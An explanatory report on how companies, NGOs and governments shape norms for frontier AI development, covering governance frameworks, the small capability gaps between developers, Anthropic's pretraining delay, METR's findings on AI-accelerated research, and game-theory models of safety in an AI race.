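# How companies, NGOs and governments coordinate on norms for AI development

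## The participants and the kinds of norm they make

A norm for AI development is a shared expectation about how companies should build, test and release artificial intelligence, whether it comes from habit, a promise, a technical standard or law. Companies, governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) all try to shape such norms. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They include OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google DeepMind in London and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. No single legislature governs them all, so much of the effort to agree on rules happens outside parliaments, through company policies, standards committees, summits and promises to governments.

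The difficulty is largely a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would gain if all of them made some sacrifice, but each gains more by leaving the sacrifice to the others. Unless those incentives change, too few members make the sacrifice and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Safety testing can work this way. A developer that holds back a model for three months of tests bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals share in any public trust that results.

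Other norms don't face this obstacle. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) distinguishes problems of this type, called prisoner's dilemmas, from coordination problems, where a scheme becomes more attractive to join as others join it. The Model Context Protocol, a common format in which AI agents call on outside tools and data, is a coordination norm. Unlike a promise to test for longer, it becomes more attractive to adopt with each program that supports it, and nobody needs to inspect for compliance.

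### Who takes part, and what they hold

Frontier developers have the models, the results of internal tests and the engineers who understand both, all of which the other participants need. They decide whether to give outsiders access, and only they can change how they train their systems.

Among chip and cloud companies, Nvidia designs most of the processors on which developers train large models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power. These companies could stop most developers by refusing to supply them, but their business depends on sales, and governments usually make the decision to withhold supply. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a survey by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, describes a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule gave the United States and 18 allies unrestricted access to advanced chips, about 150 countries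 a limited quota, and China and Russia none. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect, and continued to license exports case by case. The categories overlap, since Google designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models.

Governments bring money, purchasing power and, most importantly, legal force, which they can also withdraw. When President Trump revoked a Biden executive order, he ended developers' duty to disclose the training of models that used more than 10^26 computing operations. Governments often lack knowledge of the technology, and some have set up testing institutes to acquire it, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On weapons, governments can know more than developers. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, tests models for nuclear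 and biological dangers and can draw on secrets that developers do not have.

Independent evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit in California, assess models made by others. They can refuse to vouch for a model, but they depend on its maker for access. Campaign groups such as PauseAI have no models or legal powers, but they can give or withhold public approval. This works better on some companies than on others. In the consumer industries that Abbott and Snidal studied, campaigners targeted famous brands such as Nike and Home Depot and left alone the makers of hardware without a well-known brand. By the same logic, a company with a popular chatbot is probably easier to shame than one that supplies servers.

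Standards bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write technical documents that firms adopt because customers or regulators ask for them. Their strengths are expertise and the ability to produce texts that many parties can accept, but access is a weakness. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) records complaints at a policy forum that civil society and small organisations struggle to gain access to ISO's work.

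International organisations can bring rivals together on neutral ground and lend a text legitimacy, but they have small budgets and little power to compel compliance. Their reach is also uneven. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI rules.

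### From habit to treaty

The forms that a norm can take run, roughly, from soft to hard.

| Form | AI example | Does it bind developers in law? | Who can rule on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Publishing a "system card", a document of test results, with a new model | No | Nobody |
| Published policy | A safety framework: a developer's statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do on finding them | Not by itself | The developer |
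| Voluntary commitment | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed in September 2026 | No | No court |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems | Only where a law or contract refers to it | Auditors who issue certificates |
| Code of practice | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Not by itself; it offers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office, under the Act |
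| Statute | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 | Yes | State prosecutors and courts |
| Treaty | The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI | Only through national law | The states that join |

Some norms fit none of these rows. Natorski cites a 2023 classification by Veale and colleagues that also includes contracts and licences, such as the terms a company attaches to an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and national laws with effects abroad. The AI Act is one such law, since it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The variety is also growing. Tanner and colleagues describe a draft report that sorts AI policy instruments into layers, from the abstract to the concrete, and counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020.

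The terms "soft" and "hard" also combine several differences. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three measures. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each can be high while the others are low. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added exact rules but gave outside bodies little authority over them.

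The AI examples differ along the same lines. The Council of Europe's convention, like the Vienna one, is binding but sets out broad principles. A safety framework can set exact test thresholds with no legal duty to follow them. A norm can also combine vague wording with a strong interpreter, which Abbott and colleagues regard as a common and effective answer to uncertainty. Their example is the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, where the courts gave meaning to a few general phrases. This approach is attractive for a technology that changes within months, provided the interpreter understands the technology.

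A rule's hardness is separate from its strictness. A declaration with no legal force can have the same wording as a treaty, and a binding law can require very little. Abbott and colleagues also deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of hardness, so that researchers can investigate whether harder rules get more of it. Soft rules sometimes achieve good compliance. Abbott and Snidal point out that a norm no law requires may still be compulsory in practice when customers, NGOs or an industry association insist on it.

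Norms can also develop in a different order from the rows of the table. At a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues, one speaker described a sequence that starts with public debate and leads to principles, then regulation, then standards that show firms how to comply, and finally outside assurance and sometimes a certificate. The technical standards in this sequence come after the law and make it usable, as the EU's code of practice does for the AI Act.

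### The governance triangle

*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) presents the best-known map of who makes such rules. It classifies the codes on labour, human rights and the environment that had multiplied around multinational business since the 1980s. The triangle's corners stand for states, firms and NGOs, with NGOs defined broadly to include trade unions, academics and ethical investors. Each scheme is a point in the triangle, and the larger a group's share in running the scheme, the closer the point is to that group's corner. Responsible Care, the programme the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, is near the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups and timber companies run together, is on the side between firms and NGOs. Schemes in the middle are run by all three groups. The triangle excludes treaties because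 they address governments and reach firms only indirectly.

Rule-making involves five tasks: setting the agenda, negotiating, implementing, monitoring and enforcing. *The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019), which applies the model to social media, lists the four assets that Abbott and Snidal think these tasks require: independence from the firms being regulated, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. No group has all four where business crosses borders, and going through the tasks for AI shows why.

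Campaigners and academics are good at setting the agenda because they can raise dangers that companies would rather not publicize. Negotiation requires technical expertise, most of which developers hold, and some claim to speak for the public, which developers do not have. Implementation falls to developers because their staff must change how they train and release models. Monitoring requires independence, so developers cannot credibly do it alone, but outsiders see only what developers choose to show them or the law requires developers to show. States can enforce norms through courts and fines, but these are much less effective across borders, and a state that wants its own industry to win is hardly independent from a global perspective.

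Including everyone in a scheme has drawbacks. Few schemes sat in the middle of the triangle when Abbott and Snidal surveyed it, and several of those were temporary or weak. Adversaries distrust each other and take time to reach a bargain, so a narrower group can act first. The Forest Stewardship Council dates from 1993, and within about a year the timber industry had its own scheme, with terms more favorable to companies. Where several schemes compete, a firm can join the least demanding one.

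AI initiatives fit on the map fairly easily. California's statute belongs at the corner for states. A developer's safety framework belongs at the corner for firms, even if outsiders advised on it. Gorwa put Twitter's Trust and Safety Council there because he saw no sign that its roughly fifty outside groups held real power. The EU's AI Pact, in which companies pledge to meet some of the AI Act's transparency duties before the legal deadline, lies on the side between states and firms. ISO/IEC 42001 probably belongs there too, since Abbott and Snidal put ISO's environmental management standard there. The Partnership on AI lies on the side between firms and NGOs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded it in 2016, and its members include NGOs.

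Gorwa concedes that the map groups actors with different interests. A chip supplier and a frontier developer share a corner, though a race between developers may enrich the supplier while frightening the developer.

Abbott and Snidal recommend filling the gaps that private schemes leave through "orchestration", in which governments and international organisations steer and support other people's rule-making instead of doing all of it themselves. Some orchestration attaches conditions to a benefit. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to business, makes its borrowers follow environmental and labour rules. The US government has used its AI purchasing in this way, though for a different end. Takshashila Institution notes that an executive order makes "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" priorities in federal procurement. Gentler orchestration consists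 of convening, funding and advice. Singapore, for example, needed no new statute for its programme that pairs companies with outside testers of their AI systems. Tanner and colleagues report that strong demand led it to add accreditation for the testers.

### Who writes the rules

Under self-regulation, firms write their own rules and check their own conduct. Under co-regulation, a government sets the aim or the legal duty, and firms work out the detail under its supervision. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. In 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a forum against terrorist content. It was private in form, but Gorwa traces it to pressure from European governments, which could legislate if the companies did too little.

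Companies can also influence legislators. Gorwa cites older research in which voluntary programmes had real effects and could supplement regulation at lower cost. Gorwa also cites a 2019 study by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, which suggests that voluntary pledges by firms can reduce support for environmental legislation among activists, legislators and the general public. Both findings may be right, since a pledge can improve conduct somewhat and still prevent a stricter law.

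A multi-stakeholder process is one in which companies, governments and civil society all take part. Civil society means NGOs, campaign groups, academics and others that are neither companies nor governments. At the international level, the main contrast is with multilateral rule-making, which Natorski, following the political scientist John Ruggie, defines as the coordination of relations among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, require only two classes of participant in a multi-stakeholder process, but they also require procedural rules that spread authority so that no participant decides alone. They add that the multi-stakeholder form is much less settled than multilateralism, and that real cases vary in who may take part and who has authority over whom.

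Many people use the word "multistakeholderism" for two quite different arrangements. In one, all participants have an equal say; in the other, one participant, usually a government, consults the rest and then decides. Taggart and Abraham treat multistakeholderism as a global norm, the expectation that everyone who affects a public problem or suffers from it should help to address it, and they find that its spread has been limited. International work on AI mostly follows the consultative model. Natorski finds that companies and NGOs attend the meetings, but states decide the agenda, the wording of the text and how to carry it out. Sometimes civil society is not consulted at all. Gorwa writes that the EU left it out of most of its negotiations with social media companies, most clearly in the run-up to the code on hate speech.

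## Why no single developer sets the pace of AI

Rules slow AI down only if enough of the leading developers follow them, no matter who writes them. The frontier is the capability of the best model anyone has built, so it keeps advancing as long as one capable developer keeps working. A company that holds back slows its own models, but how much later the world gets a given capability depends largely on how far behind the next company is.

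### How close the rivals are

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei has a stake in the race, but independent measurements show similar gaps.

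Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, eight points above Google's model (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In May, Epoch AI had equated an average eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models with about four months of progress. By that rough conversion, Google was about four months behind Anthropic, and OpenAI was probably closer.

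Estimates of China's gap vary more, partly because many are percentages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3% by October, though the two figures may not use the same measure. A percentage gap in benchmark scores is also hard to convert into time, since the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain.

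*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag in months by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's current score. In June, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, and the best closed model scored 60. That nine-point gap can't be converted into months until an open model reaches 60.

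Open-weight models matter to the pace of AI development because their makers cannot recall them, and anyone with enough hardware can keep improving them. Epoch AI found that these models were four months behind the frontier on average, slightly more than the three months it had measured earlier. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

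These results put the strongest followers between three and seven months behind on most tests, at or below the short end of Amodei's range for China. But all of them compare public models, and Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that companies have more powerful models they haven't released. The results therefore partly measure who released most recently.

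### How know-how spreads

The gaps between developers stay small because none of them can keep much of what it learns to itself for long. Knowledge spreads most openly through publication. Amodei is counting on other companies to adopt technical safety methods once somebody publishes them. Methods that make models more capable can spread the same way, so companies guard them. When the evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research this autumn, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

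Staff who change companies also take knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The companies also recruit from the same pool. Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

A third channel is distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a rival's stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves the developer part of the work of discovering how to produce them. The rival can obstruct distillation by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies have started to fall behind as a result. The slightly longer lag that Epoch AI reports for open-weight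 models fits that view, but the shrinking percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence and China Daily do not. Stealing a model's weights would be quicker than distillation, since the thief would have the finished model.

Finally, competitors buy from the same suppliers. When Nvidia improves its processors, every developer that can afford them benefits. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. US export controls limit access for China, which has received about 10% of global AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. The controls don't keep all chips out. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

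### What one delay can do

A toy example shows how the gap between developers limits a company's influence. Suppose a leader would reach some capability on 1 January, a runner-up on 1 March, and a third developer, in another country, on 1 October. Each keeps to its own schedule unless it chooses to delay.

| Who delays | Length of delay | First to reach the capability | Frontier moves back by |
|---|---|---|---|
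| Leader | 6 weeks | Leader, in mid-February | 6 weeks |
| Leader | 6 months | Runner-up, on 1 March | 2 months |
| Runner-up | 6 months | Leader, on 1 January | Nothing |
| Leader and runner-up | 6 months | Leader, on 1 July | 6 months |
| Leader and runner-up | 2 years | Third developer, on 1 October | 9 months |

If the leading developer is ahead by a time *g* and delays by *d*, the frontier is delayed by the smaller of the two. A leader that delays by more than *g* loses its position without delaying the frontier any further. A company that isn't leading doesn't affect the frontier by delaying, though it may still make its own models safer. The same rule applies to a group that delays together, with *g* as the gap between the group's leader and the first developer outside it.

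Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is. It adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

A single developer can speed up AI development more easily than it can slow it down. A leader that works a month faster brings the frontier forward by a month, however close its rivals are. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

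The toy example also assumes that rivals' schedules don't depend on the leader's. A rival might react to a delay by working faster or by relaxing, which is the subject of formal race models. A rival might also depend on the leader for ideas or for model outputs to train on. The leader's delay would then delay the rival too, and the frontier could move back by more than *g*. This probably matters more for developers that rely heavily on distillation than for OpenAI and Google, which can do their own frontier research.

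### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data before its developer refines its behaviour. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (making the model behave as its developer intends), and denied that any incident had prompted it. The company would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

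Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. By the rule above, giving up that time could have delayed the frontier by up to six weeks if Anthropic was at least that far ahead. However, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, or about 6% of the time Anthropic gave up.

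The number comes from a simulation of AI research and development, which projects when AI systems will reach certain milestones and how far a policy would push those dates back. For Anthropic's delay, the simulation postpones the pretraining run but lets research continue, which is the main reason the result is small. During the six weeks, staff can test ideas, improve training methods and refine existing models, and they can use computers that the big run would have occupied. The run that begins in January uses what they have learned, so the new model arrives later than planned but is better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

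The closeness of rivals doesn't seem to explain the result, because even a developer with no competitors would lose little time if it postponed one stage and continued the rest. A developer's lead over the runner-up limits how much it can slow AI development by delaying its own work, and the kind of work it stops determines how much of that possible slowdown it achieves.

Lifland's figures for another of Anthropic's measures support this. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if this practice lasted throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but its modelled effect is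 several times larger because it recurs with each new model and interrupts the process by which one model speeds up work on the next. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the requirement would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement.

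All of these numbers are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. The commenter RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow it in ways the pretraining delay doesn't capture. Another commenter, Archimedes, suggests that the true delay could be close to zero, because Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would then have spent the following weeks refining those models anyway.

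### Whether a small group could control it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all the models at the top of Epoch AI's index in October. If the three slowed down together, rather than one acting alone, they could delay advances at the frontier by as much as their lead over everyone else. That lead is 6 to 12 months on Amodei's figures, or perhaps four months if the average lag of open-weight models is the better guide.

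Whether a domestic slowdown would be enough depends on how long the safety work takes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Both accept that the US lead is short, but they disagree about how close researchers are to knowing how to make very capable AI safe. Measuring the lead more precisely would not settle that disagreement.

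Chip suppliers have a different kind of influence because they can delay several developers at once. In the toy example, a shortage that delayed all three developers equally would delay the frontier by the same amount. However, suppliers cannot take back chips they have already sold, and developers also get more out of the same hardware by improving their methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A cut in supply would still slow research, which needs computing power for experiments, but not stop it.

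### Whether one developer could pull away

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors or, in its full form, all of it, could undermine the assumption that rivals stay close. If a better model speeds up its owner's research, the leading developer advances faster than its rivals and the gap widens. Rivals would need similar models of their own to keep up.

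METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI R&D has begun to accelerate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

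This shows that Anthropic has sped up, but not that it is getting further ahead of its rivals, who may have sped up too. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation establishes how fast OpenAI and Google are now progressing.

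If Anthropic doubles its rate of progress and a rival does not, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in two, while the rival still makes one year's worth, so the gap grows by a year of progress at the old rate. If both double their rates, a rival that was two months behind is still two months behind, but its model falls further behind in ability because those two months now contain four months of progress at the old rate.

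Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help from AI a doubling in the pace of capability growth implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

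The next step is from methods to labour. Cotra assumes that research needs labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*, in a simple formula that treats them as equally important:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If *C* stays the same, a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

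Rivals might keep up partly because, under the same formula, a developer whose AI gives it twice as much effective labour as a competitor would find new methods only about 41% faster. The competitor could cancel that advantage if it had twice as much computing power for experiments as the developer. Anthropic expects computing power to matter even more if AI systems build their successors unaided, since it would then largely determine the pace of progress. A company with a slightly worse model and many more chips could overtake the leader.

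There are also reasons to expect one developer to pull far ahead. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and under that kind of growth a few months' lead could become very large. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Secrecy would also help the leader, because rivals cannot distil a model that its owner uses only for internal research or copy unpublished methods.

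People still do essential parts of AI development. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as its models write more code. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a disagreement among experts about the future. Some expect full automation and perhaps a rapid acceleration, while others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

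If one developer pulled well ahead of the others, its restraint would also be far more effective. With a one-year lead, it could stop for nine months, delay the frontier by that long and still be ahead. The public scores show no lead of that size. In October, a full year after the start of the acceleration that METR measured, OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's.

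## How a race changes the safety a developer chooses

The gap between a leading developer and its closest rival limits how long the leader can usefully delay, and may also affect how carefully it builds its AI systems. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out most features of the AI industry, but they show which assumptions are enough to make competition reduce safety.

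### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

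A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the team's loss from the rival winning. The teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It can do one of two things:

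- undercut the leader, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own hastier AI succeeds;
- let the leader win, for a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*).

These are equally good when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to:

*s* = Δ / *e*

If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/*e*, the runner-up gains by undercutting it. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

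With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can hold a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it can hold a level of 0.4. To beat a leader at 0.4, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same payoff (half of 0.4) by letting the leader win. If the leader tried 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and its payoff of just under 0.4 would be better than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

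The leader always wins this version of the race, so the runner-up's recklessness never causes the disaster. The leader cuts its own precautions because it knows the runner-up would otherwise overtake it by taking fewer.

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because they bring the top two closer together in capability. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and *e* = 1, so that the leader's safety equals its lead. The capabilities of *n* teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 stretches, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The lead is one of these stretches, so this is also the winner's expected safety. Going from two teams to five lowers it from one third to one sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same values.

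These percentages are useful for showing the direction of each effect, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can convert a lead of a few months into a value of Δ. Safety falls as the race gets closer, as the rivals become more hostile and, in most versions, as their number grows. Hostility may be greatest between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could lead to a race to the bottom on both safety practices and regulation.

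*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms, using a newer model in which each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts total spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm a larger budget always brings the goal closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments by firms can help in some of these settings, but not in all.

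### How information can increase the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Let μ be the highest capability a team can have. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1.

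In the remaining case each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The formulas for all three cases give the following chances of disaster in a race between two teams:

| Highest capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

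Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know whether the race is close can't react to a close race. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or every team's capability depends on the setting. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know every team's capability, the winner also takes large risks if two strong teams are close. Raising μ makes capability matter more relative to corner-cutting, and knowing every team's capability then becomes more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

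The effect of adding teams also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer because it becomes less likely that every team is weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real world was close to their model's case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is much less true now. Developers can test each other's released models within hours, and public rankings show who is ahead, although unreleased models still leave some uncertainty. If the model is right, knowing more about each other has made the race more dangerous. Secrecy is not an easy remedy, though, because Armstrong and colleagues also note that it hinders teams from building the trust an agreement needs.

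### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, examines when such trust would be enough. In its simplest case, two firms each decide whether to develop AI responsibly or to cut safety. The letters below are Firm 1's payoffs, so *c* no longer means capability.

| | Firm 2 is responsible | Firm 2 cuts safety |
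|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 is responsible** | *a* | *b* |
| **Firm 1 cuts safety** | *c* | *d* |

If Firm 1 thinks Firm 2 will be responsible with probability *p*, it does better by being responsible itself when

*p a* + (1 − *p*) *b* > *p c* + (1 − *p*) *d*

Each of the five conditions for cooperation changes one term of this inequality.

| Condition | Change | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
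| High trust | *p* rises | The rival lets others see how it tests its models |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for AI when the whole industry is safe |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A careful firm keeps its customers even if a careless rival releases first |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A regulator fines the firm that cut corners |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Courts make careless firms pay for the harm they cause |

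To illustrate how the conditions interact, suppose that *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 12 and *d* = 6. Cutting safety gives a firm a higher payoff whatever the other firm does (12 against 10, or 6 against 2), although both firms would prefer 10 each to 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no amount of trust makes responsibility the better choice. If a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on any firm that cuts safety, *c* falls to 9 and *d* to 3, and responsibility becomes the better choice when *p* is above one half. If loyal customers also raise *b* to 2.5, *p* only needs to be above one third. Improving the payoffs for responsibility relative to cutting safety therefore reduces the confidence each firm needs in the other.

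Trust can also build trust, because a firm that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back. Suspicion spreads in the same way. This is why Askell and colleagues favour openness. This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different information. A firm that knows how capable its rival is can tell how close the race is, while a firm that knows how carefully its rival works can tell whether its own care will be wasted. A developer could in principle reveal its safety practices without revealing how far along its next model is, but in practice the same test results often show both.

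Real firms meet repeatedly, which should help because a firm that cuts corners this year can expect retaliation next year, so *c* is worth less than it looks. But Askell and colleagues note that if AI advances very quickly, the race becomes more like a single round, and the threat of retaliation becomes a weaker incentive. They also concede that responsibility comes in degrees, that a firm may cut safety without meaning to, and that a rival may be unable to tell whether a firm has kept a vague agreement.

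*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In the example before the penalty, an extra 25% chance of losing everything would lower *c* from 12 to 9, below the 10 a firm gets when both are careful. A firm that believed this would want to be careful as long as it expected its rival to be careful too. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that a single round between identical players has only one stable outcome, and that this outcome is worse for everybody, exactly when each player does better by cutting corners whatever the others do and all would do better if everyone showed restraint. Whether AI development meets the first condition depends on what each developer believes about the danger, and developers disagree. Askell and colleagues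 expect that disagreement itself to do damage, because cautious firms will doubt that less worried ones will reciprocate.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

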